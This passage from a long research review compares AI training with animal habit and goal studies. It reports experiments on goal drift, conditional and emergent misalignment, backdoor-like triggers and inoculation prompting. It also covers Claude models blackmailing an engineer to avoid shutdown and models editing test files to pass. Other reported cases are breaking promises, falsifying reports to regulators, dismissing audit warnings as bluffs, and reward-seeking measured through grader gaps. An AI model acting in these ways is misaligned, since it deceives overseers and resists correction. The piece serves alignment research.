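These were models from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer ones almost completely resisted messages urging them to abandon their goal. But several strayed from the goal when they took over from an older model that had already done so. Menon and colleagues also tested task replacement by letting models maximise profit for 15 steps, then editing the original instruction to ask for low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried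 on maximising profit, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason before acting.

The models that carried on seem to have been pursuing an outdated goal rather than just repeating an action, because the available stocks changed and they had to keep identifying the profitable ones. They may have inferred the goal from their history without noticing that the instruction had changed. A test that measured only whether the agent obeyed the new task would not distinguish this behavior from the example of the phone in the drawer.

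The most recent agents rarely drift from a task that stays in place. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build video games over several hours and around a thousand model calls. On the large projects, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end, but all of its work was still for the assigned game, including changes approved along the way.

Agents have more trouble when users change their minds, even when the users say so openly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six models during tasks on websites and found that even capable agents often kept acting on assumptions that the new request had overturned. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned single requests into conversations in which the user revised or withdrew parts of the request. Average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated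 information. On another set of tasks, making the agent list the requirements still in force before it answered raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of what the user now wants, which is a different failure from knowing this and acting on the old request anyway.

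## Safety training that holds in one kind of situation and not in another

When a model misbehaves, developers often train it further on examples of good conduct. If all the examples come from one kind of situation, the model may improve only in that kind of situation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. A model learned to cheat in coding tasks during reward training, then began to misbehave in other ways too. The researchers gave it safety training on chat-like prompts. Its misconduct fell to zero in tests that resembled chat, but when it worked as an agent, its rate of misconduct was still up to 70 per cent of what it had been before the safety training.

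Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude 4 models (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). It tested them on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the agent learned that it was about to be shut down, and some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats without tools, which are the commands an agent uses to act.

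Kutasov and colleagues think it unlikely that some part of training accidentally encouraged blackmail, partly because further reward training made the models behave better. In their view, safety training had left a gap, where the models fell back on what they had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. If so, the blackmail was not a habit in the sense used for rats, because no one had ever rewarded it. The cheating model is different because reward had strengthened its cheating before safety training began.

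### Misconduct that returns with a cue

Chats and agent tasks differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters, so Dubiński and colleagues used much narrower cues. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking. It gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

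In other experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used the insecure code that had made a model express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this spread of misconduct emergent misalignment. The team tried several ways of preventing it, then tested the models with and without a reminder of the training data.

| Training | Reminder in the test | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
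|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Answer in the form of a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Answer in the form of a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users had requested for teaching | The answer is for a class and for legitimate purposes | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The 0.41 per cent figure represents only about ten of 2,400 answers, since three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, and most of the effect came from two of the questions. Training on good examples afterwards had therefore removed nearly all the misconduct, whereas mixing good examples with the bad ones mostly hid it. The classroom result also depended on the model. With the same reminder, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time.

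Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples shifts a model's general tendencies and also ties some tendencies to features of the training data, such as code templates. Mixing in ordinary chat counteracts the general shift but has little effect on the tendencies tied to code, perhaps because ordinary chats seldom contain code. The small lever-pressing policy would behave the same way. Its weight for the red light changes only when the light is on, so training in the dark leaves that weight unchanged.

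In a model trained only on insecure code, the reminder raises the rate of misaligned answers from 20 to 65 per cent, so it strengthens something the model already does. After mixing, the misconduct hardly appears without the reminder, which now seems to trigger a habit or a goal rather than strengthen an existing action. But with the reminder, the models also praised extreme views and lied about subjects unrelated to code. The insecure examples had never taught them to do this, so a habit of writing insecure code can't explain it.

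### Giving the model permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to reduce the model's wider misconduct by telling it during training that cheating was allowed. The model still cheated and earned reward, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent in tests without that instruction. Anthropic has since begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

MacDiarmid and colleagues explain this by saying that permission breaks the link between cheating and bad character. Marks and colleagues explain the harmless effect of requested insecure code in much the same way.

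The rule for the lever-pressing policy offers another explanation, which resembles blocking in animals. Suppose a coding task has a weight of −2 for cheating, so the policy cheats 12 per cent of the time. Permission has a weight of 4, which raises this to 88 per cent. With a step size and reward of 1, ten rewarded cheats have these effects:

| Ten rewarded cheats | Chance of cheating later without permission | Chance of cheating later with permission |
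|---|---|---|
| Trained without permission | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Trained with permission | 21% | 96% |

When the policy had permission to cheat, it was already likely to cheat, so rewarding cheating changed it less. The task's weight rose only from −2 to about −1.3, compared with 2.0 when the policy trained without permission. But the instruction giving permission was present every time cheating earned a reward, so its weight rose too. This simple model predicts that training with permission leads to less cheating when the instruction is absent than training without it, but makes the instruction a stronger cue for cheating.

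Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues partly support this. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models later gave misaligned answers under that instruction, which calls for them, and also under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless instructions did not lead to misaligned answers from the original model or from a model trained on secure code.

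Researchers also trained models on 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a love of Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31 per cent of the time. When training included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character in role play, most models almost never said they were Hitler unless the instruction was present, and then they nearly always did. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the answer in some models. A model following that instruction would not have given the answer, so the wording seems to have acted as a cue regardless of its meaning. However, the models varied greatly, and a different inoculating instruction produced a much narrower trigger.

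These models learned by copying answers, many of which they had not written themselves. In reward training, a model learns from its own attempts, which may tie its behaviour less closely to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with false answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time after training on another model's false answers, and 11.6 per cent after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1 also gave fewer misaligned answers when trained on answers with full reasoning (3.1 per cent) than on the same answers with the reasoning removed (6.3 per cent). The researchers did not run reward training, so their experiments can't show how strongly permission comes to act as a cue in Claude's training.

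### Extinguished responses that return elsewhere

Animals show a similar pattern in what psychologists call renewal, when an extinguished response comes back in a different place. Bouton compared renewal with the return of goal-directed control.

*Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports a test with 48 rats that had learned to avoid something unpleasant by crossing from one side of a box to the other. After extinction, the experimenters tested the rats both in the place where extinction had happened and outside it. The rats made an average of 4.3 crossings outside that place and 3.2 inside it (p = 0.003). This renewal effect did not differ significantly between rats returned to the place of the original training and rats put in a new place, so leaving the place of extinction was apparently enough to renew the avoidance.

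The behavior that returns can be quite specific. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats had a row of levers, and in one experiment only the middle lever earned food. They pressed it most and the levers beside it less. During extinction, their presses became more scattered. When the rats were back in the training place, the old pattern briefly returned, although no lever earned anything.

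But renewal does not always occur. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* describes 12 rats that learned about a cue for a reward and then went through extinction in the same place. In a different place, they responded to the cue less than before. A new place can therefore weaken what an animal learned in the original training as well as what it learned in extinction. Thrailkill and Bouton's rats also pressed less in a box where they had never pressed before.

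The cheating model fits the pattern of renewal fairly well. It learned to cheat in coding tasks, learned to behave better in chat, and misbehaved again in agent tasks, which were closer to the original training. The blackmailing models do not fit, because no one had first trained them to blackmail as agents. The procedures differ too, since extinction only stops the response from having its usual effect, while safety training also rewards a different response. The comparison is mainly useful for deciding what to test, because an evaluation in the setting where safety training took place may measure only how well the misconduct is suppressed there.

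### Training on the test, and training on advice

Safety training can be given in the situations where the misconduct occurs, but in one experiment it worked much better when the training responses also discussed the ethics of the choice. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in their tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that did not take the unethical option. Its rate of misconduct in three kinds of dilemma (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much training text, to about 1 per cent.

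But this training did not improve the model's results in separate audits for many kinds of misconduct. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained it on dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike the training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the audits of the experimental models.

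The most successful alternative used training text in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. With about a twenty-eighth as much text, Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1 per cent result, and the model also did better in the audits. The training never showed the model refusing to commit blackmail, or even acting as an agent, so it can't simply have learned a response to that kind of situation. Whatever it learned from advising other people also applied to its own choices.

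The advice format alone was not enough. To produce the training data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, close to the original 22. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasons for good conduct works better than only demonstrating it. This is plausible, although the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways.

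Another experiment kept the user requests in the safety training the same but added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. The tools were of no use for the requests, yet the model's behavior in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster during reward training. If a list of tools had been a cue that safety training didn't apply, including such lists in the safety training would weaken that cue. The varied instructions could also explain the faster improvement, because the researchers made both changes at once.

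Training can also change a model's expectations before it learns any particular response. In synthetic document finetuning, developers train a model on invented documents so that it believes what they describe. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In similar experiments, the benefits lasted through later reward training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical safety training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents.

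OpenAI had less success with this approach. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AIs with one trained on documents about misaligned AIs, and the two scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests. The documents about misaligned AIs had made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

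Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote in December that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The advice data are not the only exception. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods carried over to a test the agents had not optimised for and to audits with long conversations. Existing tests already measured these problems well, which may make them easier to fix than misconduct that no one has thought to look for.

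### Four explanations for the same change

A model may behave differently in two situations because they call for different behavior. An agent instructed to pursue a goal strongly might take this as permission to put that goal first, while a chat assistant has no such instructions. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the dilemmas as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. That misreading would be understandable, but it can't explain why telling some models never to adopt unexpected characters made them adopt one.

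The persona selection model suggests that the character a model adopts could also depend on the situation. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the name of the AI in a research-sabotage dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better as "Claude" than under other names, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The change of name did not affect the opportunity for sabotage or its benefit.

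A cue-triggered goal fits some of the blackmail cases. One model wrote that its main goal was to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that it should therefore use the engineer's affair as leverage. An agent pursuing an outcome would reason this way. But the prompt had given the model that goal, and its written reasoning may not show what caused the action. A habit is a better candidate explanation for the cheating model's behavior, at least where the model repeats tricks that earned reward in similar tasks.

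None of these experimenters changed what the outcome was worth. For instance, they could have told the blackmailing model that its replacement would serve American interests just as well. If the model was using blackmail to serve those interests, it should then have had no reason to continue, whereas a model playing a villain might have carried on.

A standing goal could also produce the gap between chat and agent tasks. A model whose goal is always to get high scores would behave well in chat and cheat in coding tasks if it believed that each behavior earned high scores in its setting. To test this explanation, researchers need to change what the model believes its grader rewards.

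## Models that follow what they believe the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed that belief and measured how far the models' behaviour followed it. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A high score can't show this, because a model that writes good code for the user's sake scores just as well as one that writes it for the grader's. The two models behave differently only when they believe that the grader wants something the user doesn't.

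Of the published AI experiments, this one comes closest to outcome devaluation, but it changes which action earns the grader's approval and leaves whatever value that approval has for the model unchanged. The equivalent for a rat would be learning, while away from the levers, that its pellets now come from the other lever. A rat that presses to get pellets should then switch levers, while a rat that presses out of habit should go back to the old one.

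### Training a belief into a model

Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to rely on the prompt to change a model's beliefs about its grader, although that would be the simplest method. Their invented facts were rather implausible (one was that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop), so a model would probably doubt them if it read them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognise a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and do whatever it thought the tester wanted to see.

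They used synthetic document finetuning instead. They first described a world in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks. A language model broke the description into facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The model under study then trained on the documents by predicting the next word, much as it had in its original training on ordinary text. Afterwards it could use the invented facts in tasks whose prompts didn't mention them.

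The documents covered only what the grader and other parties prefer. None was meant to show an AI adopting the preferred style, because the model might then have copied that style regardless of who preferred it. Adams and Dickinson took a similar precaution when they removed the lever before making their rats ill.

### The grader gap

Most of the experiments concerned three harmless style choices in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list with a multi-line loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension, use single or double quotation marks, and write code that either handles errors and continues or stops at once. None of these choices has a right answer, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

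At first the researchers gave each model a belief about only one party, and the results were useless. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions might also bring comprehensions to mind.

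The solution was to set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate when the other party prefers them

Some invented numbers show how the gap separates different kinds of model:

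| What guides the model's style | Grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| The users' preference | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| A fixed style | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

Both copies are trained on equal amounts of text in favour of each style, and only the pairing of style and party differs. If the documents just made comprehensions more salient, they would do so in both copies, and there would be no gap between them. The free pellets in Adams and Dickinson's experiment served the same purpose.

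The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law, and they expected the law to matter least. They often report gaps in log-odds, because a percentage has little room to move near 0 or 100. Rises from 50 to 59 per cent and from 90 to 99 per cent are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11, which gives log-odds gaps of about 0.4 and 2.4.

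To test whether the gap identifies the right party, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One learned to please users, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For the version that learned to please the grader, for instance, the gap favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

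On three other sets of tasks, the method again gave the right answer for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards users on every set of tasks. This is plausible, but a measure biased towards the grader could produce the same pattern. Comparisons between versions of a model are therefore more reliable than the size of any single gap.

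### Checkpoints of o3

The main comparison used four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at successive points in a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. None had received safety training. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

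Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The estimated probability of a rise was above 99.9 per cent in each case. When two other parties conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so training had not made the model more obedient to every authority it read about. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on the short Python tasks, but on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

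Later checkpoints also mentioned the invented facts more often in their written reasoning. On ten of the sets, the share of the longest pieces of reasoning that mentioned them rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The later model may simply have been better at recalling what it had read. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the facts correctly, but at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest checkpoint's responses on those ten sets did so. Better recall may also be part of reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model has more reason to consider its grader. Each of the three versions of gpt-oss-120b recalled best what its own favoured party wanted.

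The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding job but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise: grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
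|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Latest | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator, gave a similar result. The latest checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing changed little, and believing that it rewards honesty accounted for most of the difference between the copies. An evaluator who saw only the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty would conclude that the model usually keeps its word. But that copy had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and it mostly disregarded this too.

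A habit of breaking promises would have survived in both copies. The result fits a model that seeks the grader's approval and is honest when it thinks honesty will earn that approval. The same motive could explain why Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chats but not as an agent. However, the honesty documents described dilemmas much like those in the tests, so this experiment provides less evidence than the style experiments about how far a belief about the grader carries over to unrelated tasks.

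### The same conflict stated in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler method of writing both preferences in the prompt, and got different results. The earliest and latest o3 checkpoints both favoured the grader, but the gap did not grow consistently with training and was often larger in the earlier checkpoint. GPT-5.5, a newer model that has had safety training, favoured the grader by 19 points against OpenAI's leadership and 40 against users when the user's message contained the conflict. Adding one line suggesting that the task contained a "subtle bug" reversed this, and the model went against the grader by 9 and 5 points respectively.

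The researchers' main explanation is metagaming, the term that *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common over o3's training. In the clearest examples, a model decided that the stated grader was a trap and that the real test was whether it would resist. It might then have chosen against the grader to please another grader that it imagined behind the first.

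Such clear examples were rare in the o3 checkpoints, so they can't account for the whole disagreement. The latest checkpoint was also worse at following ordinary instructions, which would shrink any gap that depends on text in the prompt. Both methods had passed the check with models whose preferences were known, and the researchers trust the finetuning method partly because it shows the rise they expected. They have good reasons to distrust the prompting method, but the rise in reward-seeking would be more certain if both methods showed it.

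### Fixed cheating routines

A model can cheat without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the computer to skip difficult tests. The model could do this because the marker tended to precede a high score in training, without considering how the grader works. It would then keep adding the marker even if its beliefs about the grader changed, whereas a reward-seeking model would stop once it believed that the grader penalised the marker. This is close to the difference between a habit and a goal-directed action.

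The researchers applied their measure to two cheating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. The table shows the average gap for list comprehensions between the grader and each of the other three parties.

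| Model | Grader gap before training to cheat | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, and a routine for editing tests would not explain a change in how the model builds a list. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had therefore learned something broader than a routine. Redwood's staff independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 did and reasoned about it more openly.

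Kimi K2.5 looks more like a model with a fixed routine. After it read the documents, its style hardly followed the grader's preferences, although it did edit the test file in 13 per cent of runs on a task with one impossible test, which the original Kimi never did. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader, and a model from another company may not treat that grader as its own.

Neither result shows what drove the cheating. A change in a rat's needs can affect its lever pressing and its opening of the food flap differently, and a model's style and cheating might differ in the same way. Researchers could check this directly by teaching the model that the grader now penalises edited tests, then seeing whether it stops editing them.

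### A hint labelled "reward"

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler situation, in which the user asks for an even number but a tag in the prompt attaches a reward to odd ones. Checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning often gave an odd number, and the late checkpoint did so more often than the early one.

The model's response to the hint depended on whether the label meant something worth having. It followed the hint more and more as training went on when the label was "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when the label was "cost" or "loss". A strange tag stands out in a very short prompt, and a model might assume that it is there to be used, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the tags were equally conspicuous.

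Another version of the experiment makes it less likely that the word "reward" was a cue for a habit of following hints. The experimenters wrote the hint in an esoteric programming language made of long strings of plus signs, minus signs and brackets. By the end of training, the model decoded the whole string in its reasoning and then followed the hint. A familiar word in the prompt could not have triggered the decoding, though the decoded word may have influenced what the model did next.

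The late checkpoint sometimes kept following the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. Warnings that most responses would be audited had some effect but did not stop the behavior. When the prompt said that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

This could be a fixed response that is insensitive to devaluation, or the model may not have believed the warning. A model that doubts a warning has no reason to act on it, just as a rat that still likes its pellets has no reason to stop pressing the lever. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which is another reason to train beliefs into a model instead of just telling it what to believe.

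The version of o3 that OpenAI released followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, probably because of safety training. The experimenters consider it an open question how much that training removed the tendency rather than just masking it.

### Where a model seeks reward, and what for

A large grader gap is evidence against a pure habit, but it doesn't show whether the goal is always present. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of task. A model might think about its grader when it works as a coding agent, in settings that resemble its training, but only try to satisfy the user in a chat. The researchers chose coding tasks partly because tests and scripts give clear signs of what a grader will check. Those signs could also be cues that switch the goal on, and the experiments did not remove them.

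Everyday use suggests that something like this may happen. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* notes that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. But the essay's author, who uses the model almost every day to design software and write code, has hardly ever seen it cheat.

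The essay separates "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the model learns from the conversation, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to new evidence. It attributes nearly all the bad behaviour in ordinary use to reflexes. For example, Claude Opus readily accepts that a user dislikes a behaviour and then continues it. A model pursuing the user's approval, or even the approval of an easily fooled judge, should have stopped.

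One of Højmark's co-authors disagreed, replying that models fairly regularly cheat in ordinary coding too. The essay's author accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the two differ mainly about where and how often this happens. Both could be describing their experience accurately if they use the models for different work.

However, a model that behaves well in a design discussion could still have reward as its goal. Such a discussion has no answer key or hidden tests, so the model may have nothing to exploit. To show that a cue switches reward-seeking on, an experimenter would have to remove the cue while the model still believed that a grader was scoring it.

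A *small* gap is hard to interpret for another reason. Models usually answered correctly when asked directly about the invented facts, but often failed to recall them during a task. A belief the model doesn't recall can't affect its choice, so the experiment may fail in the same way as a devaluation that is too weak. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure many times before the beliefs reliably influenced behaviour. With a new model, they could not tell whether a gap near zero meant that the model ignored its grader or that the documents had not worked.

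Finetuning on the documents may also have changed the model in other ways, which the researchers did not broadly check. Most results come from a single finetuned copy for each condition, though when they repeated one condition five times with a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points of each other. The evidence for a rise over training comes from one run of a model that is now old, on mostly short tasks. Newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that unspoken reasoning about graders increased over the training of Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

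Future models may also realize that the documents contain invented information. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses and found one in which a model suspected this, but they could only search for doubts that the models had written down.

Even if we measured the grader gap perfectly, we would not know why a model seeks reward. A model that wants approval for its own sake can behave just like one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid retraining that would change its other goals, as the behavioural selection model would predict. Both would switch from loops to comprehensions when they learned that the grader preferred comprehensions.

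The discussion of the toy environment shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid such a blatant cheat, since developers could notice the fault and train it away. One of the experimenters replied that the checkpoint had not yet been trained to seem well behaved, and that such a small offence rarely leads developers to retrain a model heavily, so a model with a hidden aim might correctly judge that cheating carried little risk. The checkpoint's written reasoning did not make its motive clear, because it went back and forth over what the testers might want it to think they wanted.

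Changing what approval leads to would separate the motives. If a model came to believe that its scores no longer affected its training, its release or anything else that happened to it, it would have no reason to pursue them as a means, but might still pursue them for their own sake. Changing that belief would be much closer to devaluing the outcome than anything Højmark and colleagues did, since they changed how a model could earn approval without changing its value.

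## How to run a devaluation test on a model

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber published a design for an outcome devaluation experiment on an AI agent, which they have not yet run. They wanted to know whether an agent could help explain compulsion, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. In a 2011 experiment by Gillan and others, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but knew less about which outcome each response earned. When told that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than the volunteers did. Either their knowledge of outcomes was too weak to guide them or their habits were too strong. De Wit and colleagues had tried and failed to create habits in healthy people, and they thought this favoured the first explanation, weak goal-directed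 control.

The design uses two identical copies of an agent. Both earn rewards for giving certain responses to certain cues, but one trains briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback, as in an extinction test. They also check whether each copy has learned which response earns which outcome. Finally, they silence the network's direct pathway from cue to response. The table lists each explanation's predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome.

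| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of outcomes | After silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists after brief and long training alike | Impaired | Still persists |
| Excessive habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Stops |

If an agent has learned what its responses earn but a habit overrides that knowledge, silencing the habit should let the knowledge guide the response again. Manusky and colleagues found this in overtrained mice when they silenced part of the striatum. Removing a habit will not supply the knowledge if the agent has barely learned it.

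Silencing is the hardest step because researchers can rarely separate a network's habits from its goals. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues that shows the difficulty. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked how much it preferred each task. Pushing the activity along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have passed over, but removing the direction left its ordinary choices almost unchanged. Other parts of the network must have been enough to produce those choices. An experimenter who silenced only part of a habit would likewise see the agent persist, and might wrongly conclude that the habit was not the cause. If silencing damaged the agent, it might stop responding for that reason, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the habit. To rule this out, the experimenter should check that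 the agent still responds for outcomes that have kept their value.

Experimenters can make the outcome worthless by telling the agent that it no longer has value, or by giving the agent the outcome in a separate phase with zero reward and no explanation. The separate phase has the same drawback as with the maze agents, since it changes the weights and might simply weaken the response.

The two methods may also lead to different behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving a shock after it, by watching someone else receive one, or by being told a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly, but the group that had only been told did not react when the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously. An agent might similarly say an outcome is worthless after either kind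 of devaluation but act on that fact after only one, so it is worth trying both.

### An agent that has read about habits

Unlike a rat, a language model has read that long training produces habits. It might keep responding after long training because the text it learned from usually describes that result. Schulz and Scheuber propose two ways to check for this.

One check is to ask other models to forecast the result. At least two models from other developers read what the agent will read, then predict how a person in the agent's position would respond and how a model would. The experimenters decide in advance how close a prediction must be to count as correct. If the forecasts are right, the result could have come from familiarity with the literature, although it could still reflect a real habit. If they are wrong and the result holds up in repeated runs, the model's internals are worth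 examining more closely.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its anxiety score rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state resembling anxiety or just gave the answers that such texts make likely.

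In a devaluation experiment, the forecasting models may well predict the textbook result that an agent will persist after long training, so seeing it persist would be weak evidence of a habit. Silencing a pathway is more informative because it changes the network but not the text, so the text can't explain a change in behaviour.

The other check uses what Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, which is the agent as it was before training, given a description of the training to read instead. If it then behaves like the trained agent, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, training did something that the description could not. The experimenters must first show that the copy can use such a description in another task, since a small model may be unable to. Even then, this check is weaker than a failed forecast because reading about training and going through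 it may affect a model differently. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies that used a machine trained on text made either check.

These precautions matter most to a psychiatrist who wants to learn about people. If a developer's agent keeps cheating when cheating has become pointless, the developer has a problem whatever the cause. The cause still matters for fixing the behaviour, because an agent acting out a familiar story might stop if the prompt no longer resembled that story.

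### Adding the cue to the test

Schulz and Scheuber's design changes the value of the outcome but always presents the cue. To test whether a goal depends on the cue, an experimenter has to vary both, which gives four conditions.

Take the coding agent that runs a project's tests. In half the trials, the tests are in a folder named "tests", as they were during training. In the other half, the same files are in a folder named "checks", and the instructions explain what they are. The cue has gone, but running the tests works as well as before. In half of each set, the user needs working code, and in the other half the user has cancelled the project and will delete the code unread. Suppose the agent does 200 trials in each condition, with these invented results:

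| Folder | Code needed | Code worthless | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tests" (cue present) | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| "checks" (cue absent) | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The standard error shows how far each drop might be off by chance. For two percentages written as fractions p and q, it is:

standard error of the drop = √(p(1 − p)/200 + q(1 − q)/200)

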